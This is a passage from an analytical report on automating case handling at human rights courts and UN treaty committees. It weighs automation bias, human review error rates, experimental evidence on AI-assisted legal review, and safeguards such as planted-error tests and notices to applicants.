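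An emergency measure that the chairs recommended in 2025 could make this riskier. It would let committees handle repetitive cases and clearly inadmissible complaints in writing, under a "silent procedure", in which a draft normally takes effect unless a member objects by a deadline. In Strasbourg, a single judge at least has to approve each rejection. If a program drafted a committee's rejection, a member of staff forwarded it unread with thirty others, and no committee member opened the file, the rejection would be fully automated, even though any member could have stopped it.

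It is unclear how many committees use the silent procedure for complaints. The procedure saves scarce meeting time, though it would be much safer if one named member had to confirm having read each file. The committee chairs adopted it as an exceptional measure, but at their 2026 meeting they worried that such measures were becoming normal.

The UN's known digital tools are much more basic than a drafting program. According to ISHR's joint submission, the UN launched an online complaint form in December 2023 and has begun developing a submissions portal and a case-management system without dedicated funds. A consultancy notice reposted by UN Talent, *Treaty-based complaint case management and workflow analysis*, mentions delays and inconsistencies in processing complaints and the limited capacity of the existing database. None of the tools described in these documents recommends an outcome.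 A database that reliably showed which complaints had waited longest would probably help applicants more than a program that predicted who would win.

### Learning from a small case law

UN Geneva (2026) reported that the Human Rights Committee decided 45 complaints in March 2026. The Committee found 11 inadmissible and found violations in all 34 that it decided on the merits. Because none ended in a finding of no violation, researchers could not use these cases to test whether a program can correctly identify when a state has complied with the treaty.

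A language model may need few examples from the committees, but a committee would still need enough cases to test it. A model that correctly identified all 11 inadmissible complaints in a test could still miss nearly one in four in general, because a model with a 24% miss rate has about a 5% chance of identifying all 11 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

Developers could add Strasbourg judgments to the test, but the Strasbourg Court and the UN Human Rights Committee sometimes disagree. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the Court accepted the French ban on full-face veils. In *Yaker v. France* (2018), the Committee found that applying the same ban violated the complainant's freedom of religion. A program trained on the Strasbourg judgment would probably have predicted the wrong outcome in *Yaker*.

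With so few cases, there is also less to gain from automating decisions. UN staff told the treaty body chairs that the funding formula provides 70 weeks of a lawyer's time for every 23 complaints, or about three weeks per complaint. Members' approval of the finished draft probably takes a small part of the time, so removing it would save little. Software that helped the lawyer find documents and earlier decisions could save more.

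### Mistakes in non-binding views

A committee's views are not binding, so if it wrongly finds a violation, the government can explain why it disagrees and refuse to pay compensation. But an applicant whose complaint the committee wrongly rejects may have nowhere else to bring it. The lack of binding force is therefore a reason to tolerate some mistakes against governments, but not mistakes against applicants.

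Views can also have domestic legal effects. In 2014 the UN committee on discrimination against women found that Spain had failed to protect Ángela González Carreño and her daughter, who was killed by her father during an unsupervised visit. Spain did not compensate González Carreño, but in 2018 its Supreme Court relied on the committee's findings and awarded her €600,000.

Where no national court enforces their findings, the committees depend on persuading governments to comply. If a program had written the reasons for a finding, a government that wanted to ignore it would have an excuse. The committees may therefore need to be more careful than a court about automated drafting, even though their decisions have less legal force.

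### The first review in the Americas

The Inter-American Commission receives many more complaints than the UN committees register. In 2025 it received 3,357 complaints (called petitions) and reviewed 2,771, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. At this first stage, it rejected 2,040 of the reviewed petitions (74%), opened 533 and asked for more information about the other 198.

At this stage, the Commission checks only whether a petition appears to meet the requirements. The Rules of Procedure assign initial processing to the Commission's permanent staff, the Executive Secretariat. A petitioner's case may therefore depend mainly on a staff lawyer's assessment, with no equivalent of a single judge involved. If a program recommended rejecting a petition, the lawyer might be the only person to check the recommendation. The Commission's figures do not show whether software helps with this review.

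There is a strong case for speeding up the Inter-American Commission's handling of petitions. In a statement published in Scoop's *IACHR Thematic Hearing On U.S. Counternarcotics Operations In The Caribbean*, the US government complained of petitions "languishing" with the Commission, "sometimes for decades". The government had an interest in criticising the Commission, because it was disputing the Commission's right to examine another matter at the time, but delay is a serious problem even if the statement exaggerated it.

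As a compromise, software could recommend opening a petition but never rejecting one. Lawyers could then deal quickly with petitions that clearly met the conditions and read the rest as they do now. But opened petitions still have to go through the admissibility and merits stages, so faster opening could simply move the queue to those stages.

The Inter-American Court has much less reason to automate. The Commission referred only 33 cases to it in 2025. The Court's judgments bind states and often order measures designed for the victims, such as a new investigation or a public apology. The Court could use a formula like the one for Strasbourg prison cases to calculate part of an award, but not to determine what a particular family needed.

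### The African Charter's rule on members

It is uncertain whether the African Commission or the African Court uses software to sort complaints or draft decisions, but the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights limits what the Commission could automate. Under Article 55, the Commission's secretary sends its members a list of complaints, and the Commission considers a complaint if a simple majority of them agrees. A program could prepare the list, but the members must decide which complaints go ahead. Article 55 is a clearer basis for requiring a human decision at the first stage than anything in the European Convention.

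The Charter's admissibility conditions are also hard to turn into rules for a program. Applicants must complain within a "reasonable period", which a program cannot check by counting days, as it could with Strasbourg's four-month limit or the American Convention's six-month limit. Complaints must also not use insulting language about the state. In *Ligue Camerounaise des Droits de l'Homme v. Cameroon* (1997), the Commission objected to phrases including "regime of torturers". A program could easily find such words, but an applicant who complains that the police tortured him can hardly avoid using similar ones. Deciding whether he has gone beyond the accusation and insulted the government requires judgment.

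The African Court's decisions bind the states concerned, so a mistaken finding against a government has greater legal consequences than one by a UN committee. Few states let individuals apply directly to the Court, so its caseload is small and, like the Inter-American Court's, gives little reason to fully automate decisions on the merits.

### Urgent requests

These bodies can ask a state to protect someone before they have decided the case, for instance by postponing an execution or a deportation. The UN committees call these requests interim measures, the Inter-American Commission calls them precautionary measures, and the two regional courts can order provisional measures. At the UN, 166 of the 306 complaints registered in 2025 involved interim measures.

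Software could be most useful for urgent requests for protection, because a message that arrives on Friday evening may concern a deportation flight on Saturday. But a wrong refusal could lead to someone's death. The Inter-American Commission received 1,969 requests in 2025 and granted 73 measures, so a program's overall accuracy would be a poor guide to how well it identified people in danger.

A program should therefore be allowed to alert staff without human approval, but not to refuse a request. It could search each new message for an execution date or a flight number and call the lawyer on duty. A false alarm would waste a few minutes, but alarms would lose their value if there were too many. A request that triggered no alarm could be left until last, so a person would still have to read every request within a fixed time. At half an hour each, reading all 1,969 requests would take about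 985 hours a year, somewhat more than half of a full-time job. Assessing the serious ones and contacting the governments would take much longer, and automatic refusals would not remove that work.

Relatives of disappeared people can ask the UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances for an "urgent action", in which the Committee asks the state to search for the missing person. By the end of 2025, the Committee had registered 2,210 urgent actions. It had closed 538 after the missing person was found, alive in 420 cases, and had suspended another 311 because the person who made the request had stopped replying.

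Using a timer to suspend files when relatives stop writing would save work, since 657 open urgent actions were waiting for follow-up, but the relatives may have stopped because someone threatened them. A program could send reminders, but a member of staff should try another way of reaching the family before the committee suspends the search request.

### A complaint to the Committee against Torture

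Suppose Hana fled Ethiopia after police tortured her, and a country outside Europe plans to deport her in six days. Her lawyer uses the UN's online form to complain to the Committee against Torture and asks it to stop the deportation. Software could have a different role at each step. In the table, "Neither" means that software should neither decide nor recommend an outcome, although it could still help staff find documents.

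| Step | Defensible use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Registration:** confirming receipt and alerting the duty lawyer | Full automation | A false alarm does little harm |
| **Registration:** checking for missing documents and parallel complaints | Recommendation | There may be a good explanation |
| **Urgent request:** asking the state to delay the flight | Neither | A mistake could be irreversible |
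| **Admissibility:** checking whether Hana used the national remedies | Recommendation | Documents show which appeals she made, but not whether the others could have helped |
| **Merits:** deciding whether she risks torture | Neither | The answer depends on her credibility and on conditions in Ethiopia |

According to guidance from ISHR, Hana's lawyer must supply her personal details, the facts, proof of her consent and information about other international complaints. The consent form is missing because the detention centre has not let the lawyer visit. The online form should accept the complaint anyway and let staff ask for the consent form later, because the committee might otherwise not learn about Hana until after the flight.

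The program also finds her name in a letter to the UN Special Rapporteur on torture and warns that another international body is already examining her case. The warning is useful but should not stop registration, because the committees do not normally treat a letter to a special rapporteur as a competing complaint. A lawyer who knows this can dismiss the warning in a minute.

At the admissibility stage, the program correctly reports that Hana did not appeal to the highest court. But an appeal there would not have delayed her deportation, so she may not have had to use this remedy. The program could recommend asking both sides about the appeal. A recommendation to reject the complaint would be based on the assumption that the appeal could have protected her.

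The merits are harder. Hana said in her asylum interview that the police arrested her in January 2022, but in a handwritten statement she gave the year as 2014. The dates are consistent, because January 2022 fell in 2014 in the Ethiopian calendar. The translation software copies the number, however, and the summary lists an eight-year difference between her accounts. Even if the dates did conflict, the committee would not expect a torture survivor to remember every detail accurately.

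A committee member who reads the interview record and the statement could ask Hana's lawyer about the dates. If the members see only the summary, they may conclude that she invented the arrest. Under the silent procedure, a draft rejecting her complaint for that reason could take effect without any member asking about the dates.

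## Whether the human reviewer really decides

The case for semi-automation depends on a human reviewer being free to reject the program's recommendation. That freedom protects applicants only if reviewers use it when the program is wrong. Researchers have tested whether judges, law students and civil servants do so, but apparently have not yet tested people who decide human rights complaints.

### Two opposite mistakes

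**Automation bias** is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. **Discounting bias** is the tendency to reject a correct recommendation. Suppose a program counts Andrei's four months from the wrong day and proposes rejecting his complaint as late. A judge who signs without looking at the delivery slip may be showing automation bias. A lawyer shows discounting bias if the program correctly flags that the infirmary recorded his bruises before the alleged fall and she ignores this because she distrusts software.

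Fikfak told the Council of Europe meeting that both depend on how much people trust the technology and on who is accountable for the final decision. She warned that people may treat a tool as a "moral buffer" that makes them feel less responsible. In 2021, she had expected Registry lawyers to assume that an algorithm would seldom be wrong, which would make it "a proxy or subordinate decision-maker".

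How often a reviewer overrides a program does not show which bias is affecting the reviewer's decisions. If ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who overrides those ten ends up with no mistakes, while one who overrides ten correct recommendations ends up with 20. Both override 10% of the recommendations, but the second makes twice as many mistakes as someone who accepts every recommendation.

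To separate the two biases, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer:

| | The program is right | The program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Correct result | Possible automation bias |
| **Reviewer rejects** | Possible discounting bias | Correct result |

Researchers also need a comparison group, because a reviewer working alone might have made the same mistake. If 40% of unaided reviewers overlook a wrong date, and 65% overlook it after a program has approved it, the program probably explains the 25-point difference. To test for discounting bias, researchers can give two groups the same correct advice, telling one group that it came from a colleague and the other that it came from a program. If the second group rejects the advice more often, its members are reacting to the source rather than the argument.

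### Default judgments in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a registry's work. It involved debt collection cases in Los Angeles, where companies that have bought old debts ask the court for judgment against people who have not responded. Court staff spend about four minutes on each case, checking over a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the claim is in time and whether the documents support the sum. Defendants respond in only 6% of these cases, so usually nobody points out a mistake. A single judge in Strasbourg also decides without hearing a reply.

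The researchers first had law students re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one random sample, although six had defects of the most serious kind. The court's staff did not have the AI assistant, so reviewers can evidently approve requests too readily even when no program influences them.

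Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant from a language model. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the file that support the answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly chose who would see the recommendations, and asked everyone to review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The students with the assistant were, on average, 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster per requirement.

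To measure over-reliance, the researchers counted the cases in which assisted students followed a wrong recommendation although unassisted students got the answer right. They found some for most requirements, but not many. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more by following good advice than they lost by following bad advice. Four of the seven requirements illustrate how the results varied:

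| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

In the last row, the assistant did slightly better alone than with a student reviewing its work, although this may be chance. But the students found 17 of the 18 defective requests with its help and only 11 without it. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also rejected a few more valid requests. When checking the chain of ownership, which requires more reasoning, the students found only three of the six defects, with or without the assistant.

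These results probably apply fairly well to dates, signatures and missing documents in Strasbourg, because a lawyer can check a quoted date in seconds. They apply less well to deciding whether a complaint is manifestly ill-founded, because usually no single sentence in the file answers that question. The students also had a checklist and more than twice as much time as the court's staff. They used the assistant for only one session, and the researchers warn that people may come to rely on it too much or too little over weeks and months. The researchers and the court are planning a year-long study to test this.

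### Judges with risk scores and officials with advice

American criminal judges have used risk scores for much longer. A score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime, and often comes with a recommendation about bail or sentence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and finds little evidence that judges simply follow the recommendations. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Their decisions were not significantly better or worse than decisions made without it.

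The influence of such tools on judges may fade over time. In Virginia, sentencing recommendations gradually had less effect on judges' decisions. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool, then gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Judges who often override an algorithm can still decide badly. In Virginia, judges tended to depart from the recommendations in favour of people who were married or employed, but they imposed longer sentences on Black defendants. In a 2025 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some of the 62 judges they examined did better than the algorithm. The freedom to override helped when judges noticed facts that mattered. The more successful judges took more account of aggravating circumstances and violent charges, while the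 less successful ones jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little.

A Strasbourg judge is more likely to defer than a bail judge, for two reasons. A bail judge who receives a score still has to make the decision, whereas a single judge in Strasbourg receives a finished rejection, and signing it takes less effort than doing anything else. Bail judges can also learn from experience, because a defendant who absconds doesn't turn up in court, but if a single judge wrongly rejects Andrei's complaint, the Court may never find out.

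Registry lawyers are perhaps more like civil servants, who also work from files. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not, possibly because a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had just made Dutch officials more cautious. The experiments are good evidence that officials do not defer to advice just because it comes from a machine, but they do not show that officials check either kind of advice carefully.

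AI can mislead experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. A mistaken diagnosis shown next to a photograph may be a better comparison for a draft rejection than a risk score is, because the diagnosis and the draft both give the expert a complete answer.

Across many kinds of tasks, human review often adds less than people expect. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. The experiments covered such different tasks that their average is a poor guide to the Strasbourg Registry,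 but they suggest that reviewers must be good at the task themselves.

Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion in 2022, after examining 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable. He wanted authorities to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. His claim that oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that even a brief human review made a procedure seem fair. The Los Angeles results weaken his claim that people cannot do the job, because those students caught most mistakes. But the assistant showed them the passage to check, and it is much less certain that a reviewer would notice a mistake that only a full reading of the file could reveal.

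### How review changes the error rate

A short formula shows when a reviewer improves on a program. Let *e* be the program's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part is the program's errors that survive review, and the second is the new errors that the reviewer adds.

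Suppose 5% of a program's draft decisions are wrong, and a judge catches 30% of the wrong drafts and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the judge misses 35 of the 50 wrong ones and overrides 19 of the 950 correct ones. The result is 54 mistakes, or 5.4%, which is worse than the program alone. If the judge catches 60% of the wrong drafts, 20 remain, and with the 19 wrong overrides the error rate is 3.9%.

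The judge must catch 19 of the 50 errors, or 38%, to offset the mistakes that review adds. This becomes harder as the program improves. If the program were wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, a judge who wrongly overrode 2% of its correct recommendations would add about 20 mistakes, so review would increase the total even if the judge caught all ten errors.

The Court can still have good reason to keep the judge when review raises the overall error rate, because the formula gives equal weight to wrong rejections and unnecessary examinations. If all 1,000 drafts propose rejection, the judge saves 15 arguable complaints but also causes 19 unnecessary examinations. Most people who care about applicants would accept that, even though the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.4%.

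The calculation changes if a program recommends examining a complaint and the reviewer can reject it, because each wrong override then ends an arguable complaint. This is a good reason to let one reviewer overrule a recommended rejection, but to require a second opinion before anyone rejects a complaint that the program has recommended for examination.

These percentages are invented. To get real ones, the Court would have to measure *d* and *w* for its own judges and lawyers. It would have to do this separately for easy and difficult conditions, because a judge might catch nearly every wrong date but hardly any misunderstood complaints.

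### Minutes for each draft

How many errors judges catch depends partly on how long they have. Single judges made 27,488 decisions in 2025. The following estimate assumes that each decision has its own draft, that the judges share the drafts equally, and that a judge works 1,600 hours a year. The number of single judges and the share of their time that they spend on this work are also assumptions. The table compares 20 single judges with the highest possible number, all 46 judges:

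| Share of working time | 20 single judges | 46 single judges |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (80 hours) | 3.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10% (160 hours) | 7 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 20% (320 hours) | 14 minutes | 32 minutes |

With 20 judges spending a tenth of their time on these decisions, each draft gets about seven minutes. The actual time must vary between judges, because the Court assigns single judges to particular states and some states generate far more complaints than others. A judge with 3,000 drafts a year would have just over three minutes for each.

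In seven minutes, a judge can read a short draft and look up a date, but can't read the file. The law students who re-examined the Los Angeles cases needed 14 minutes on average to apply a checklist to about 55 pages. At two minutes a page, Andrei's thirty pages alone would take an hour, before the judge had opened any of the national decisions. The judge could therefore notice that the draft counts from the wrong day, if someone has put the delivery slip on top of the file. But if the draft leaves out the beating, reading it would give the judge no reason to look for one.

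Judges with an average of seven minutes per draft could spend two minutes on each of nine drafts and 52 minutes on the tenth, which would be long enough to read most of that file properly. They would probably catch more serious errors this way than by dividing their time equally, provided that the program did not choose which files they read.

### Ways to make review more than a signature

A reviewer who decides before seeing the recommendation cannot be influenced by it. Some evidence suggests that the order matters. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases when they received an algorithm's advice. This suggests that people keep to their first view, which prevents automation bias but can also lead them to disregard good advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human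 Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) cites research showing that people tend to stay consistent with themselves, particularly under pressure.

Registry lawyers could record their own view on each of Andrei's complaints before seeing the software's assessment. Single judges could not do this in seven minutes per case, because they would have to read the file first. If the lawyer's view differed from the software's assessment, the file could go to a second lawyer, so that nobody had to admit a mistake. However, the software would no longer save the lawyer any reading time, and saving that time may be the reason for buying it.

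The Registry could plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. It could take old complaints that the Court had found admissible, attach drafts rejecting them, and mix them with the ordinary work, but it would have to stop these drafts before any letter went out. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers watch whether supervisors notice bad outputs and override them correctly. Such a test is much more informative than a checklist on which someone confirms that the supervisors know about automation bias.

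Such tests need a fair number of cases. If a judge catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which extends below the 38% needed to break even. If all the judges together catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. This pooled result measures how well the judges review as a group, which matters more than ranking them. Expecting a planted error may also make people more careful with real drafts, although the studies discussed here did not test this.

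Requiring written reasons for acceptance has less direct support. If judges must explain only their refusals, accepting a draft is always quicker, and this requirement would remove that temptation. But judges who are short of time could soon paste in the same sentence each time, or have software write it for them. It would be better to have the reviewer cite the page that proves the decisive point. In Andrei's case, the judge would have to open the delivery slip to cite the page showing when the period began.

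Several studies summarised by Worledge and colleagues found that a program's free-form explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations, while explanations that helped people check the evidence could reduce the problem. In a 2024 experiment by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues with 206 law students, highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. This is a reason for the Registry to try highlighting Andrei's own words before it relies on software that replaces them with a summary.

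Of these methods, only random re-examination can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. The Los Angeles audit used it and found defects that routine review had missed. In Strasbourg, lawyers who had not seen the draft could read a random 1% of the files in full before the rejections became final. In 2025 that would have been 275 files, or 275 hours of work at an hour each. If the judge in the first example had reviewed those files, about ten of the rejections would be wrong. Re-examination would correct those ten, but its main use would be to help the Court estimate how many of the other 27,000 rejections might also be wrong.

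Even careful re-examiners sometimes disagree. In Los Angeles, two students agreed 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the requirement, so the researchers took the majority view of three. Lawyers would probably disagree more often about whether a complaint is manifestly ill-founded. Disagreement among experienced lawyers would be useful evidence that the complaint is not manifestly ill-founded.

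The evidence on training is mixed. Fikfak and Helfer wrote in their Verfassungsblog article that training and warnings have had limited success in reducing these biases. Five months later, Fikfak told the Council of Europe meeting that training and warnings can help if they teach people how the system works and what its limits are. Both statements can be true if general warnings do little but practice with a particular tool does more.

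A large trial in Pakistan suggests that training changes how judges use AI. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One received a legal chatbot called JudgeGPT and a course on using it, another received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course. The chatbot course consisted of six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments, in which judges practised checking the chatbot's answers against their sources. Judges who took it used the chatbot much more than those who received the chatbot with the general course. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, where a false answer is harder to detect, and more often had it improve or summarise texts.

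Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with a typical share of these judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, while appeals per case fell slightly. A stable appeal rate is reassuring in Pakistan, but it could not be used to check single judges in Strasbourg, because nobody can appeal their decisions. The trial shows that training can steer judges towards safer uses, but the researchers did not test whether judges noticed wrong answers.

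Reviewers also need to know that refusing a draft will not count against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of reviewers who work under speed targets. This seems especially important for Registry lawyers. If their managers count finished files, a lawyer who spends an hour on a doubtful recommendation will appear less productive than one who accepts it in five minutes.

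Of these methods, planted errors and random re-examination seem the most valuable, because they measure whether review works. Having reviewers decide first is probably the strongest protection in an individual case, but it takes too much work to use everywhere. Training and written reasons are easy enough to adopt anyway, although the Court should not treat them as proof that its reviewers are independent.

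### The comparison with Registry lawyers

Defenders of semi-automation can reply that judges already approve drafts they did not write. This practice long predates artificial intelligence, and the states accepted it when they created the single judge. If a judge has only a few minutes for each draft, the review was already brief before any program offered recommendations. The Dutch experiments support this reply, because participants followed advice from human experts as readily as advice from algorithms.

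This is a good argument against demanding more of software than of people. If the Court plants errors in a program's drafts, it should plant them in lawyers' drafts too, and it might find that judges miss just as many. But the argument depends on the draft playing the same role in both cases, which it does only if somebody has still read the file.

At present, a judge can reasonably spend only a few minutes on a draft because a Registry lawyer has examined the application first. If a program reads the application and the lawyer only checks its output, the lawyer also becomes a reviewer. Two people would then approve Andrei's file, possibly without either having read it. The lawyer's check planned for the online form would prevent this only if the lawyer reads the whole application instead of confirming that each sentence in the summary is true.

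A second reviewer also helps less if both reviewers rely on the same summary. If a lawyer and a judge each independently caught 30% of a program's errors, 49% would remain (0.7 × 0.7). With a shared summary, the judge would tend to miss whatever the lawyer had missed, and the share could stay close to 70%. Judges can already repeat a lawyer's mistakes in this way, but the lawyer now starts from the applicant's own words and would in future start from the program's version of them.

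A lawyer who hesitated over the beating might also tell the judge or ask a colleague, whereas a language model can write an equally confident paragraph about a strong case and a weak one. Developers could make the program display a confidence level, but this helps only if the program makes errors more often when that level is lower. However, a program's mistakes may follow a pattern. Once the Registry knows that the program confuses the date of a decision with the date of delivery, lawyers can check every file for that mistake. The mistakes of many colleagues are harder to check for because they are more varied.

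Over several years, reviewers may become worse at catching the program's errors, even if the program does not change. Fikfak warned the Council of Europe meeting that people who depend on AI may fail to develop critical thinking and writing skills. Today's Registry lawyers learned to recognise an unusual complaint by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, but their successors may have read mainly summaries. Having new lawyers draft some cases without the program would preserve this skill, though it would slow the work somewhat.

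Software could also leave judges with less time for each draft, because a Registry that drafts faster can send more drafts to the same single judges. If the number of drafts doubled and the judges' hours stayed the same, the seven minutes for each draft would fall to three and a half.

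## Telling applicants, testing the tools and correcting mistakes

If reviewers often miss a program's mistakes, a court needs other ways to find them. Fikfak has proposed the fullest set of precautions for the Strasbourg Court, from an assessment before the Court adopts a tool to a notice for each applicant. The Court has adopted some of them for its online application form, but it has said much less about how it will check the software that routes cases and drafts decisions.

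### Assessment and consultation before adoption

Fikfak told the Council of Europe meeting in May 2026 that the process should begin with a human rights impact assessment. In it, the Court would explain how the tool fits its goals and procedure, describe the expected benefits and foreseeable risks, and set out how it would reduce those risks and train judges and staff. The Court would also have to find out whether working with the tool changes which applications succeed. She added that this is not a productivity assessment, so a finding that lawyers finish drafts 20 minutes sooner would not be enough.

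Satterthwaite also wants courts to ask whether another solution would be less risky. For example, instead of using a language model to classify complaints, the Registry could add a box to the form for applicants to tick if officials had used violence against them. This would be cruder, and some people would fill it in wrongly, but the software would be less likely to miss Andrei's beating.

Ryngielewicz said that the Registry analysed its existing tools and consulted its staff before deciding to build the Case Processing Gateway. His presentation does not mention a human rights impact assessment. Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence and judicial systems* explains that the EU's AI Act will require courts that use high-risk systems to carry out a similar assessment, publish information about the system and tell people about decisions it assisted. The Act does not bind the Strasbourg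 Court, but it would be awkward for a human rights court to tell applicants less than a local court in Belgium is required to tell them.

In their Verfassungsblog article, Fikfak and Helfer call for a public review of any tool that contributes to decisions on admissibility or the merits. States, lawyers, litigants and civil society groups would discuss which tool to choose and how to introduce it. Fikfak and Helfer also suggest that an external body might oversee these tools. Choosing its members would be difficult, because if governments appointed them, those governments would be helping to supervise software that sorts complaints against them. Satterthwaite thinks the judiciary must be responsible for adopting any tool that might affect judges' decisions, after judges have had the chance to consult technologists, lawyers and the public.

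The Strasbourg Court has working groups that follow its AI projects, and it also meets its users. The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA, 2026) reported that a meeting with non-governmental organisations and litigators in March 2026 covered the Court's approach to processing cases. Outsiders will test the online form, but there is no sign yet that they will test the Gateway, even though a routing mistake could do more harm than a confusing form.

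### A trial with Registry lawyers

Fikfak wants courts to run experiments on how people interact with a tool before introducing it. Courts should find out who will use it and whether those people know enough to judge its output. The Registry's trials of its translation software and procedural chatbot may show whether those tools produce good output, but if a tool recommends outcomes, the Registry also needs to test what lawyers do with its recommendations.

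The Registry could start by running the program on new files without showing lawyers the results. The developers could then look for obvious faults without affecting any applicant. In a second stage, the Registry could randomly divide 2,000 files into two equal groups and let lawyers use the program for only one of them. Suppose that lawyers proposed rejecting 850 of the 1,000 files they handled alone and 880 of the 1,000 they handled with the program. This difference could be due to chance, but only barely. If it were real, the program would cause about 900 more proposed rejections for every 30,000 applications.

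The extra rejections might be correct, because the program might have found missed deadlines that lawyers working alone had overlooked. To check, experienced lawyers would have to read a sample of files from both groups without knowing which group each file came from. This would take weeks, but no other part of the trial could show whether the program had improved the decisions.

### Publication, monitoring and withdrawal

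Fikfak and Helfer want a court that has adopted a tool to explain to the public how it chose and checked the tool, where the tool fits into the procedure, and why the results are accurate and trustworthy. Fikfak wants the Court to publish the impact assessment, the training it gave and the effect on outcomes. Amnesty International warns that commercial secrecy often prevents such disclosure when public bodies buy software from companies, so a court should settle the right to publish test results before signing a contract.

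The Strasbourg Court's guidelines require it to communicate openly about its use of artificial intelligence. The most detailed account so far is Ryngielewicz's presentation, a technical text in French that the Council of Europe compiled for government experts. Few applicants will find it. The Court could publish a short version for applicants on its website, as it did for the shortened Russian procedure.

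A public list of official tools would still miss some uses. Spoenle reported signs that lawyers, and some judges, increasingly use public chatbots without official approval. In a 2023 UNESCO survey cited by Satterthwaite, up to 44% of judges and other court staff had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines. If a Registry lawyer pasted Andrei's form into a public chatbot for a quick summary, neither the impact assessment nor the published list would cover that use.

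Fikfak and Helfer want courts to keep monitoring a tool's accuracy and consistency and to recalibrate it when necessary. The Strasbourg Court's guidelines also provide for regular reviews. The Court should compare results by language and state, and between applicants with and without a lawyer, because a single overall figure would not show if a program worked well for complaints in French but badly for those in Georgian. It should also record which version of the program handled each file. If the developers discovered in June that the March version misread delivery dates, the Registry could find every affected file.

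Fikfak and Helfer's article does not set out when a court should withdraw a tool. Satterthwaite cites the nearest proposal, in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called on states to prohibit any AI application that nobody could use without breaching human rights law, and to stop using high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. A court could apply this by setting a limit in advance, such as a maximum share of wrong rejections in a random sample, above which it would switch the program off. Switching it off would be harder after several years of use. Ryngielewicz said that the Registry had already redistributed work and retrained some staff because of AI. If it no longer had enough lawyers to read the files, it might keep a faulty program to avoid a growing queue.

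### Which cases need a notice

Fikfak and Helfer also want courts to tell applicants about the use of software in their own case. If a program assisted with a substantive decision, such as one on admissibility or the merits, the court should tell the parties at least what type of tool it used and whether it accepted, modified or rejected the tool's recommendation. At the May meeting, Fikfak described the duty more broadly, saying that applicants should be told whether and how automation or AI was used in their case.

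The broader duty would make the notice almost meaningless in Strasbourg. Because the Registry produces its letters from templates, nearly every applicant would learn that the Court had used automation. The narrower duty could miss a program that closed an incomplete file, because closing a file is not formally a decision on admissibility. It could also miss a summary, since it contains no recommendation. It would be better to require notice whenever the software could have affected the result. That would cover a program that summarised or classified the complaint, but usually not a letter template.

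At the same meeting, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, the President of the European Law Institute, listed some unsettled questions, including whether courts should disclose prompts, software versions and technical details, and what should happen if they do not. Andrei could do little with a version number, but a lawyer with several similar cases might use it to show that they had all gone wrong in the same way. The Court could keep such details in the file and provide them on request.

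Telling the parties that judges rejected a recommendation could also cause problems. If a program recommended finding no violation and the Chamber ruled for Andrei, the government could cite the Court's own software against the judgment. Satterthwaite reports UNESCO's concern that judges may come to write their reasons to justify departing from the system rather than to explain their decision. This is another objection to using such predictions at all. For the tools that Fikfak and Helfer accept, the Court could reduce the problem by disclosing a rejected recommendation only after the case has ended.

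### A sample notice

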